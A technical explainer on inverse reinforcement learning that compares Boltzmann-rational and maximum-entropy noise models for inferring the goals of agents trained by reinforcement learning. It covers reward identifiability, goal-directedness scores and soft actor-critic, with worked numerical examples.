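# How well Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models describe agents trained by reinforcement learning

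## How a noise model links an agent's actions to its goal

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. An observer watches what the agent does in different situations and looks for a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, that would explain the behaviour. Researchers developed the method mostly with people in mind, such as taxi drivers choosing routes. But the agent can also be a program trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Someone who has such a program may not know which reward its makers used, or may doubt that it learned to pursue that reward.

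An observer has to assume something about how an agent's goal produces its actions. The usual assumption is that the probability of the agent taking an action grows exponentially with how good the action is. Psychologists and economists developed this assumption to describe people, and how well it describes a trained program is a separate question.

### A world with two rooms

In a simple example, an agent starts in a room with two doors. Door A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Door B gives no reward and leads to a hall with four more doors, each of which gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode.

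The start room and the hall are states, and going through a particular door is an action. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the agent's probability of taking each action in each state, so an agent that takes door A four times in five has π(A|start) = 0.8. The reward function assigns each door a reward, which is 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.9 for each hall door. In longer problems, researchers usually multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a hall door would be worth only 0.81 from the start room, but this example doesn't use discounting.

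The action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Q* is the action value when the agent acts optimally afterwards. Here Q*(start, A) = 1 and Q*(start, B) = 0.9, since 0.9 is the most an agent can collect after going through B. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action in a state and another action, in this case 0.1.

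Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state:

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

An agent that always uses the same hall door has zero entropy there, while one that uses all four doors equally often has an entropy of log 4, about 1.39 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

The last term, KL divergence, is the average extra log-loss from predicting one distribution's outcomes with another distribution. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to whatever happened. Suppose the agent takes A 80% of the time and an observer predicts 50%. The observer's average log-loss is higher than that of someone who knew the true policy by 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats per choice. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

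### Why Bayes' rule needs a likelihood

Now hide the payments from the observer, who has narrowed the goal down to two candidates. One is the reward function above; call it A-best. The other, hall-best, swaps the numbers, so that A pays 0.9 and each hall door pays 1. The observer considers them equally likely, then watches ten episodes in which the agent takes B seven times and A three times. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of each candidate R:

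P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the observer's prior, one half for each reward function. P(actions | R) is the likelihood, the probability that an assumed model of behaviour gives to the observed actions under a given reward function. The rewards alone don't determine the likelihood. An observer who knows that A gives a reward of 1 and the hall doors give 0.9 still can't tell how often an agent with that goal will go through B. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) treats the model of the agent as a replaceable part of the method. Changing the model changes the likelihood but leaves the rest of the calculation the same.

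The model that links an agent's goal to its actions needs some noise. Without noise, the agent would follow an argmax policy, which always takes the action with the highest value or probability. Under either candidate goal, it would have gone the same way all ten times. A split of seven to three therefore has probability zero under both goals, and Bayes' rule can't compare them.

An epsilon-greedy policy picks a random action a fixed fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the highest-valued one. That makes the split possible, but an epsilon-greedy agent is as likely to make a serious mistake as a minor one. Most of the literature instead uses two noise models that make serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes these two models and perfect optimality as the standard models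 of the field.

### Two softmax likelihoods

A Boltzmann-rational policy has action probabilities proportional to exp(βQ*):

π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ*(s,a′))

The function on the right is the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly it favours better actions. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β goes to infinity the probability that it takes the best action approaches 1. For values in between, the choice depends on the action gap, because the odds of the best action over another are exp(β × gap). In the two-room world with β = 5 and A-best as the true reward, those odds are exp(0.5), about 1.65 to 1, so the agent takes A 62% of the time.

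Terminology and notation vary between papers. Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, although a higher value means less noise, and Bajgar and colleagues write it as α. A value of β means little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

This policy is odd because Q* assumes optimal play from the next step onwards, while the model has the agent making mistakes at every step. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes a self-consistent variant that replaces Q* with the value of continuing under the same noisy policy. Neither version rewards the agent for having more choice later on.

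The soft-optimal policy does. It maximises reward plus weighted entropy, summed over the whole episode, and the entropy weight α fixes how much reward a nat of randomness is worth. To find it, one replaces action values with soft action values, which also count an entropy bonus for every later decision:

Q_soft(s,a) = E[ r + γ V_soft(s′) ]

V_soft(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and E averages over the next states that might follow. In a problem with a last step, one works backwards from the end. The second line, known as log-sum-exp, is a smoothed maximum. It comes out a little above the best soft action value in the state, and further above when several actions are nearly as good. As Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, note, it approaches the ordinary maximum as α goes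 to zero, which recovers ordinary action values. The policy is then

π(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α) / Σ_a′ exp(Q_soft(s,a′)/α)

This is a softmax again, with β = 1/α, over different numbers.

The difference matters even with two rooms. Each of the four hall doors has a soft action value of 0.9, since nothing follows it. With α = 0.2, which matches β = 5, the hall's soft value is 0.2 × log(4 × exp(0.9/0.2)) = 0.9 + 0.2 log 4, or about 1.18. This exceeds the reward of 1 behind door A because soft value rises with the number of doors to choose from. The soft-optimal agent therefore takes B 71% of the time, while the Boltzmann-rational agent takes it 38% of the time.

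| Policy, with A-best as the reward | Takes A | Takes B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.995 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 5 | 62% | 38% | 0.962 |
| Soft-optimal, α = 0.2 | 29% | 71% | 0.929 |

The soft-optimal agent earns 0.033 less reward than the Boltzmann-rational agent but has about 0.40 nats more entropy over the episode. At α = 0.2 that entropy adds 0.08 to its objective, which more than makes up for the lost reward. Cundy and Filan's self-consistent variant would still take A 62% of the time, because the four hall doors give the same reward and no mistake there lowers it. So the whole gap between the two policies comes from the entropy bonus. Haarnoja and colleagues draw the same distinction when they compare the two ideas as ways to train agents. A softmax over ordinary values adds randomness at the current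 step but does not steer the agent towards states where it could act randomly later.

In a world without chance or discounting, a soft-optimal agent follows each complete path with probability proportional to exp(total reward/α). It takes the path through A 29% of the time and each of the four paths through the hall 18% of the time. It therefore heads for the hall more often than for A, even though the path through A has the highest reward. An observer who assumed that the more frequent first move was the more valuable one would rank the two moves in the wrong order.

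The two policies are the same when there is only one decision to make, and more generally when every action leads to the same future entropy bonus. They differ when some actions close off later choices and others don't.

Many papers call the soft-optimal policy the "maximum causal entropy" policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that causal entropy counts only the randomness of the agent's choices, given what the agent knows at the time. In a stochastic environment, an entropy bonus that also counted the environment's randomness would reward the agent for choosing actions with unpredictable outcomes. Gleave and Toyer also note that the model is useful for inverse reinforcement learning because it treats suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so every set of demonstrations has positive probability and no single mistake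 can rule out a reward function.

The observer described earlier saw seven Bs and three As. Under the Boltzmann-rational likelihood with β = 5, the hall-best reward makes each B 1.65 times as likely as the A-best reward does, and makes each A less likely by the same factor. With four more Bs than As, the odds are 1.65 to the fourth power, or about 7.4 to 1, so the observer assigns 88% probability to hall-best. Under the soft-optimal likelihood, the agent usually chooses B under either reward, 71% of the time under A-best and 87% under hall-best. The three less likely As therefore outweigh the seven Bs, and the observer assigns 72% probability to A-best. Both calculations use the same data, prior and temperature.

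### From human choice to trained agents

The softmax came into this field from the study of human choice. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the ratio between a person's chances of picking two options does not depend on which other options are available. If every option has some chance of being picked, it follows that each has a fixed strength and that people choose in proportion to strength. When strength is written as the exponential of a utility, this rule is a softmax. According to Decision Science News, Luce meant it as a deliberately simple theory whose failures would be informative, not as the correct theory of choice. It left out the effects of similarity and context. The economist Daniel McFadden made it into a practical statistical tool. His account in Access Magazine credits Luce along with Thurstone and Marschak, and describes a 1971 study of travel demand in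 Pittsburgh that modelled where people went and how they got there. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* that every logistic regression on discrete choices implicitly assumes the rule, and neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists use it routinely.

Inverse reinforcement learning took it up in 2007. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of Q* times a constant, which stood for their confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. A year later Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected with an example much like the two rooms. Three routes to a destination are equally good, and two of them share their first turn. A softmax over Q* gives those two 25% each and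 the other 50%; their alternative, a softmax over whole routes, gives each a third. They fitted both models to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers (in Pittsburgh again) and tested them on 7,403 other trips. Routes predicted by the whole-route model overlapped the real ones by 78.8% of distance, against 77.3% for the softmax over Q*, and the average log probability of the real routes was −6.85 against −7.91. The gain in overlap is small, and the gain in probability is a good deal larger. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, then extended the idea to worlds with chance in them, which produced the soft-optimal recursion above. (They use "softmax" for the log-sum-exp, a trap for anyone reading the two literatures side by side.)

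Their main argument for it concerns the observer more than the agent. If an observer knows only the rules of the environment and the average features of the agent's behaviour, such as how many miles of motorway a driver covers per trip, then the maximum-causal-entropy distribution is the prediction with the smallest worst-case log-loss. This gives the observer a good reason to predict cautiously, but no reason to think that the agent is maximising entropy.

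Cognitive scientists came to the softmax by studying how people infer each other's goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do this by inverting a model of rational planning. Their model planner chooses actions by a softmax over expected value, with β setting how deterministic the choices are, and Bayes' rule is used to infer the goal from the actions. In their first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations of a dot moving through a maze and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. A version of the model in which the goal could change along the way, with β = 2, tracked the average ratings closely. This result is evidence about how observers infer goals. It doesn't show that the softmax describes an agent's behavior, because the experimenters drew the dots' paths themselves.

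Some arguments suggest that the noise in human agents' actions should look roughly like this. Cundy and Filan cite work that derives a Boltzmann policy for a decision-maker who starts out indifferent and has limited energy for finding out which actions are good. Skalse and Abate defend the soft-optimal policy with the example of a train journey. A traveller who might miss a connection may sensibly prefer a slower direct train to a faster route with several changes, and an entropy bonus roughly captures that preference for plans that still work after mistakes. Both arguments concern reasoners with limited attention, and both substitute for a mechanism that nobody can specify.

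Ramachandran and Amir also name an agent that learned its policy by reinforcement learning as a possible subject, but they rule out one that is still exploring with an epsilon-greedy policy. They tested the method on two simulated agents in random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. One agent had learned by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates action values from experience, and they stopped its training a little short of the optimal policy. The other maximised its reward over a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered rewards closer to the truth than an earlier algorithm that assumed an optimal agent. However, they did not compare the softmax with any other noise model, so it is unclear whether the softmax described either agent's mistakes or did better only because it allowed for mistakes at all.

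An observer can do better than that with a trained agent, because its noise comes from a known algorithm. The randomness might come from an entropy bonus in the training objective or from an exploration rate that a programmer set. The agent's mistakes might also not be random, if training stopped before its value estimates were right. None of this has to resemble human choice, so before using a likelihood made for people, an observer should find out whether the training algorithm produces a softmax over values and, if so, over which values.

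## Deciding what counts as a good fit

An observer who knows the exact probability of every action in every state still can't tell from this alone whether the agent is soft-optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that any policy which gives every action a positive probability is exactly soft-optimal for some reward function. An observer who is free to choose the reward can therefore fit any such policy perfectly, whatever process produced the behaviour.

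### A reward function for every policy

Cao and colleagues give the reward function explicitly:

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

Here v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Different choices of v give different reward functions with the same soft-optimal policy.

The formula comes from running the soft-optimal recursion backwards. In a soft-optimal policy, the log-probability of an action depends on how far its soft action value lies below the soft value of the state:

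α log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s)

Replacing Q_soft(s,a) with r(s,a) + γE[V_soft(s′)] and solving for r gives the formula, with V_soft in place of v. The formula works for any v. Substituting it for r in the recursion, with v as the value of the next state, gives soft action values of α log π(a|s) + v(s). Their log-sum-exp is v(s) + α log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1, so v satisfies the recursion. When γ is below 1, the recursion has only one solution, so v is the soft value function and π is the soft-optimal policy.

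Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk numbers. A policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers in the reward function free, one value of v for each state.

In the two-room world, the Boltzmann-rational agent takes door A 62% of the time, and the soft-optimal agent, with α = 0.2, takes it only 29% of the time. An observer who assumes that the Boltzmann-rational agent is soft-optimal can still match its behavior by adding a penalty of 0.28 for going through door B. This penalty equals the hall's entropy bonus, 0.2 log 4, and cancels it exactly, so the soft-optimal agent also takes door A 62% of the time. A penalty of 0.77 would make it take door A 95% of the time, like the epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1.

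When the reward is unrestricted, the Boltzmann-rational likelihood can also perfectly fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. A reward function that achieves this is Q*(s,a) minus the discounted value of the best next action, where Q*(s,a) is log π(a|s)/β plus any constant for the state. A perfect fit in one environment is therefore no evidence for either likelihood.

Economists have the same problem when they infer people's preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one can always use log π(a|s) as the reward, which is the formula above with α = 1 and v = 0. This reward only restates the policy, so it fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can still give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

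### Making the question testable

An observer can avoid this by using the reward from training, restricting the class of rewards, or requiring one reward function to explain the agent's behaviour in several environments.

Using the training reward is the simplest option, and it suits experimenters who train an agent so they can compare likelihoods. Each softmax likelihood then has only one free parameter, its temperature. A bad fit could still mean either that the likelihood is wrong or that the agent learned to pursue something other than the training reward. The second explanation is less likely in simple tasks where the agent collects nearly all the available reward.

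If the training reward is unknown, the observer can restrict the candidates, for example to rewards that depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that a policy is soft-optimal for such a reward only if, for every pair of actions a and b in every state,

α [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] = γ (E[v(s′)|s,a] − E[v(s′)|s,b])

With 10 states and 4 actions, 30 independent log-ratios have to come from 10 values of v, which is impossible for most policies. Economists often restrict the reward differently, by assuming they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. This picks out a single reward function, but it doesn't test the likelihood. As Rawat and Rust explain, there are then exactly as many unknown rewards as free numbers in the policy, so the fit is still perfect even if the anchor is wrong.

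The third approach is to change the environment, for example by bricking up three of the four hall doors. The Boltzmann-rational agent still takes A 62% of the time, since Q* depends only on the best door in the hall. The soft-optimal agent loses its entropy bonus but still faces the toll, so it now takes A 87% of the time. The observer could remove the toll to match the Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour in the altered hall, but the reward would then no longer fit the original hall. No value of α solves this, so this agent's behaviour in the two versions of the hall rules out soft-optimality. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two environments differ enough in their discount factor or in where actions lead, at most one reward function fits both, up to a constant.

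Their theorem assumes the agent is soft-optimal in each environment. A trained network that has never seen the bricked-up hall might carry on as before. To apply the test fairly, the observer has to retrain the agent there with the same reward or have good reason to think it generalises.

In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) suggests a check that doesn't require a reward: whether the ratio between two actions' probabilities stays the same when other actions are added or removed, as Luce's rule requires. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 fails, because it is 19 times as likely to choose the best action as any one alternative when there are two actions, and 37 times as likely when there are four. Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a plausible value for each action from its beliefs and takes the highest, also fails. In an example from Pitis, adding a third action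 lowers the odds between the original two from 3:1 to 2:1.

Many policy networks pass this check automatically if the experimenter removes an action by deleting its score. These networks compute a score for each action and apply a softmax to the scores, so the deletion can't change the ratios between the other actions' probabilities, even if the scores have nothing to do with reward. The check also can't distinguish a Boltzmann-rational policy from a soft-optimal one, because both are softmaxes.

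### Measuring fit in nats per decision

Once the observer has limited the rewards, the candidate likelihoods can compete on how well they predict the agent. If a model gives action a probability m(a|s), a natural measure of its misfit is

misfit = E_s[ −Σ_a π(a|s) log m(a|s) ] − E_s[ H(π(·|s)) ]

where E_s averages over the states that the agent visits. The cross-entropy, on the left, is the model's average log-loss on the agent's actions, and the policy's own entropy is the loss that even a perfect model would have. Their difference is the KL divergence from the policy to the model, in nats per decision.

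The number can be read as a rate of evidence. At 0.19 nats per decision, about 16 decisions give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the true policy over the model. At 0.01 nats, reaching the same odds takes about 300 decisions, so an observer with a short record of behaviour would hardly notice the error.

It also helps to compare the misfit with that of a uniform model, which gives every action the same probability. Take the soft-optimal agent in the two-room world, which goes through A 29% of the time, and assume that the observer knows the true rewards. Under those rewards a Boltzmann-rational agent takes A at least half the time, so the best available β is zero. The misfit in the start room is then 0.09 nats, the same as for the uniform model. A Boltzmann-rational likelihood is therefore no use at all for predicting this agent, although a misfit of 0.09 nats might look small on its own. (A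 negative β would fit perfectly, but it would describe an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible.)

In the reverse case, the soft-optimal likelihood with α = 0.053 fits the Boltzmann-rational agent exactly, because one free number can match one probability. After someone bricks up three hall doors, the same model predicts that the agent will take A 87% of the time, but the agent takes it 62% of the time. The misfit is now 0.19 nats, against 0.03 for the uniform model. The observer should therefore also test the model on states that weren't used to fit the temperature, preferably ones with different action gaps or different numbers of later choices.

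With exact action probabilities, the observer can calculate the misfit directly. With only a record of actions, the observer can still estimate the cross-entropy easily, but the policy's entropy is harder to estimate. If the agent has visited a state only a few times, its choices there tend to look less random than they are, which makes every model's misfit look too large. This error doesn't affect the difference between two models' misfits, because the policy's entropy cancels out.

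When a language model reasons before it acts, the exact probabilities it gives to actions can be misleading. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through text versions of grid mazes. Once the model had finished reasoning, it gave its chosen move a probability close to 1, even when it might have chosen a different move after reasoning again on another run. They therefore estimated the policy from how often the model made each move over ten runs of each maze. They compared this estimate with the optimal policy using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence but stays finite when one distribution gives some moves zero probability.

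The model departed further from the optimal policy in larger mazes, in those with more walls, and at greater distances from the goal. A Boltzmann-rational agent could show the same pattern, because discounting shrinks the differences in value between actions far from the goal, but Arghal and colleagues did not fit a softmax likelihood. When they put a useless key on one of two equally short paths, the model picked it up in 67% of runs. This result is harder to explain with a softmax over the task's rewards, because some of the model's choices seem to have depended on a feature that the reward function ignores.

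### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built a score that is closely related to this measure of misfit. They wanted to say how strongly a system pursues a goal, and followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can reasonably attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. To calculate the score for a given reward function, one considers the soft-optimal policies for every value of β and picks the one that best predicts the agent. The score is the average log-probability that this policy gives to the agent's actions, minus the log-probability under a uniform model, summed over all decisions. In terms of KL divergence,

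score = KL(agent‖uniform) − KL(agent‖best soft-optimal policy)

The main example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Its reward is +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, and it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The two actions differ in reward by 2, so a Boltzmann policy matches the mouse's 4 to 1 odds when exp(2β) = 4, which gives β = ln 2. This policy predicts the mouse's actions with an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a uniform guess, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

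A model can fit an agent well and still get a low score. The soft-optimal model reproduces the 80% mouse exactly, so its misfit is zero, and its score is low only because the mouse's behaviour is quite random. To judge the fit, one has to compare the score with KL(agent‖uniform), the highest score possible for that policy. For this mouse, both are 0.19.

Doubling the rewards leaves the score unchanged, because the best β halves and the policy stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as an advantage over the common practice of putting a reward straight into the softmax with β fixed at 1. Under that practice, a mouse that always finds the cheese gets an average log-probability of −0.13, and doubling the reward raises this to −0.018, so a change of units makes the mouse appear more goal-directed.

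They tested the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, the wind blows the agent an extra square upwards. The goal gives +10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. They scored optimal policies for goals between one and four squares long, and epsilon-greedy policies with ε from 0.1 to 0.9. They scored each policy twice, once for the true reward and once for the best reward depending only on the state that a small neural network could find.

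| Policy in CliffWorld | Score, true reward | Score, fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

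MacDermott and colleagues correctly conclude that the score falls as a policy becomes less optimal, but the soft-optimal model with the true reward also fits the ε = 0.1 agent badly. No model can score higher than KL(agent‖uniform), so the fitted reward's score of 26.1 means that at least 26.1 nats of this agent's behaviour are predictable. With the true reward, the model captures only 2.4 nats, or at most 9%. This is probably because of the cliff. Random steps beside it lose a lot of reward, so even a slightly random epsilon-greedy agent gets much less than an optimal one. The best β is the one at which the soft-optimal agent gets the same average reward as the real agent. But a soft-optimal agent avoids mistakes that lose a lot of reward, so it can get that little only by acting almost at random everywhere else.

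The fitted reward makes the same agent look strongly goal-directed, even though random steps don't depend on reward. Restricting rewards to states therefore still left a lot of room for the network to fit noise as preference. The search also missed the best reward for the one-square goal, since the fitted reward scored lower than the true one. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method can stop short of the best reward.

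The optimal policies lose points for a different reason. When the goal is longer, many routes do well, and the soft-optimal model spreads its predictions over them. The actual policy always heads for the nearest part of the goal. An agent can thus be perfectly optimal and still score less than half as much as it did with the one-square goal. (The score rises slightly between three and four squares, so the decline isn't completely steady.)

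These are small experiments on optimal policies and noisy versions of them, without the errors that a real training run leaves behind. MacDermott and colleagues list several other limitations:

- Calculating the score requires running other policies in the environment, so a record of behaviour is not enough, and it may take too much computation in large environments.
- The result depends on which variables the reward can use. If the reward can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.
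- The score covers only the states that the agent visits. Two policies that differ in the starting state alone may go on to visit different places and get very different scores.
- A policy that does as badly as possible can score as highly as one that does as well as possible, because β can be negative.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, so it can't objectively measure whether the system has a goal. That is a reasonable objection to using the score to detect agency, but fit is what matters when choosing a likelihood. Their example of a maze without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other, is still a useful warning. An observer learns little about which likelihood is right from decisions that don't affect the reward, however many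 there are.

### Measures that leave out the softmax

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) avoids choosing a temperature. Xu and Rivera ask how much more likely a policy is to come from drawing a random reward function and solving for a near-optimal policy than from drawing a policy at random. To estimate this ratio, they train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier gives probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). They tested this on 10,000 random environments with 10 states and 4 actions each, and the most useful feature for classification was whether a policy stayed in some state. In some versions they also favor rewards that are zero almost everywhere, which makes it harder to explain a policy with a contrived reward. But they allow for mistakes by sampling epsilon-greedy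 policies, so their ratio assumes a noise model and can't be used to choose one.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an agent's performance against what its abilities would allow, on a scale where 0 means random performance and 1 means full use of those abilities. This separates an agent that can't do a task from one that isn't trying, which a likelihood with a single temperature does not. But it measures only results, and two agents with the same results can make quite different mistakes.

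None of these works trains agents with several algorithms and compares how well the epsilon-greedy, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal likelihoods predict the agents' actions in held-out states. MacDermott and colleagues come closest, but they fit only the soft-optimal family. They mention an earlier method by Orseau and colleagues that assumes epsilon-greedy noise for much the same purpose. Without a direct comparison, researchers have to choose a likelihood based mainly on how each training algorithm shapes a policy.

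## Agents trained to maximise reward plus entropy

A softmax likelihood is most likely to fit an agent whose training objective adds an entropy bonus, weighted by α, for every decision, including later ones. If training reaches the optimum of that objective, the agent is soft-optimal and its inverse temperature is 1/α. Algorithms that pursue this objective with neural networks come close to that optimum but don't reach it, and each of their approximations changes the policy differently. PPO, a popular algorithm, usually adds a bonus for the current decision only, which leads to a different policy.

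### Why the optimum is a softmax

Take a single decision in which action a is worth Q(a). The agent picks its action probabilities to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) + αH(π)

Write p(a) = exp(Q(a)/α)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(Q(a)/α) over all actions. Then Q(a) = α log p(a) + α log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

α log Z − α KL(π‖p)

Only the KL divergence depends on the policy π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π = p. The best policy is therefore the softmax p, with β = 1/α, and its value is α log Z, the log-sum-exp in the soft-optimal recursion.

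When the agent makes several decisions, the same argument applies at each step of the backwards recursion, with Q_soft in place of Q. Haarnoja and colleagues prove the result for problems without a last step and for continuous actions, where the sum in Z becomes an integral.

The same algebra gives the cost of departing from the softmax. Let π* be the soft-optimal policy, and let V^π be the reward plus weighted entropy that an agent with policy π actually collects. Adding up the loss at every decision gives

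V_soft(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = α E_π[ Σ_t γ^t KL(π(·|s_t)‖π*(·|s_t)) ]

In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for worlds without chance or discounting, with α = 1. The KL divergences on the right measure how poorly the soft-optimal likelihood fits, in nats per decision. In the two-room world with α = 0.2, the soft-optimal agent collects 1.246 in reward plus weighted entropy, and the Boltzmann-rational agent 1.199. Dividing the difference by α gives 0.23 nats, which is the KL divergence between their choices in the start room.

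When α is small, training therefore puts very little pressure on the agent to get its action probabilities right. With α = 0.01, an agent can be one nat per decision away from the soft-optimal policy and lose only 0.01 per decision in its objective.

### Soft Q-learning

If the problem is small enough for a table of values, one can start from any numbers and repeatedly replace each Q_soft(s,a) with r + γE[V_soft(s′)]. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that this converges to the true soft action values. It converges because adding d to every input of a log-sum-exp adds exactly d to its output. If no entry in the table is wrong by more than d, no soft value is either, and discounting shrinks the error to γd. Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about 22 sweeps through the table with γ = 0.9 and about 229 with γ = 0.99.

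Tabular soft Q-learning works without a model of the environment. After each observed transition, it moves one entry of the Q-table a small step towards r + γV_soft(s′). The usual convergence argument for Q-learning applies because the update is still a contraction on average. Convergence requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The agent's exploration policy doesn't bias the final values, because the log-sum-exp in V_soft covers all the actions in the next state, not just the one the agent takes.

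Any real training run stops with some error left in the action values. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if two softmax policies have the same α and their action values differ by at most d, the KL divergence between them is at most 2d/α. For an error of 0.1, this bound is 1 nat when α = 0.2 and 20 nats when α = 0.01. Hoeffding's lemma gives a tighter bound for small errors, d²/(2α²), which is 0.125 nats for the same error at α = 0.2. An error that is the same for every action in a state does not change the policy there.

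The bound motivates an algorithm that sets α separately in each state, in proportion to how much two value estimates disagree, so no single β describes an agent trained this way.

### Soft actor-critic, step by step

A robot's joint can turn by any amount, so a program can't list all the actions and sum over them. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) handles this with two kinds of neural network. A critic estimates soft action values, and an actor outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian. The agent draws a sample from this Gaussian and applies tanh to keep the action between −1 and 1. Training alternates between acting and updating the networks on random batches of stored experience.

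The critic update moves Q(s,a) towards a target:

r + γ [ Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

Here a′ is an action that the current actor samples in the next state. Averaged over these samples, the bracket is the actor's expected action value plus its weighted entropy. The critic therefore learns the soft action values of the current actor, which are lower than the optimal ones. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy* (2025) restates the proof that a critic with zero loss has exactly the current policy's values. If the actor can't represent the softmax in some part of the environment, the critic assigns lower values to the actions that lead there, reduced by α times the KL divergence at each later decision. The target also comes from a moving average of past critics, which steadies training but lags behind the actor.

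Soft actor-critic trains two critics separately and uses the smaller of their estimates, both in the target and when updating the actor. Otherwise, the actor would favour actions whose value a critic overestimates. But if the two critics have independent, normally distributed errors, the smaller estimate is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 for a familiar action and 0.5 for one the agent has rarely tried. The rare action's value is then underestimated by about 0.25 more than the familiar action's, and at α = 0.2 the odds of choosing it fall by a factor of 3.6. An observer could easily mistake this for a preference. The size of the bias varies between versions of the algorithm. In the pseudocode of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, the actor uses the average of the critics' estimates.

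The actor update adjusts the Gaussian to reduce

KL( π(·|s) ‖ exp(Q(s,·)/α)/Z(s) )

This is the "reverse" KL divergence, with the actor's distribution first. It is convenient because it needs samples only from the actor, and Z(s) drops out of the gradient. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions, alternating exact critic and actor updates converges to the best policy the actor can represent. The best Gaussian may still be far from the softmax. In practice, the actor and critic take turns making small gradient steps, so the actor often doesn't reach even the best Gaussian, as *Bidirectional Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) notes.

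The last update tunes α. A good value of α depends on the scale of the rewards, so the designer sets a target entropy instead. The algorithm lowers α when the policy's average entropy is above the target and raises it when the entropy is below. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives minus the number of action dimensions as a common target, which is possible because the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. If actions range from −1 to 1 and the noise is Gaussian, this target corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 per dimension.

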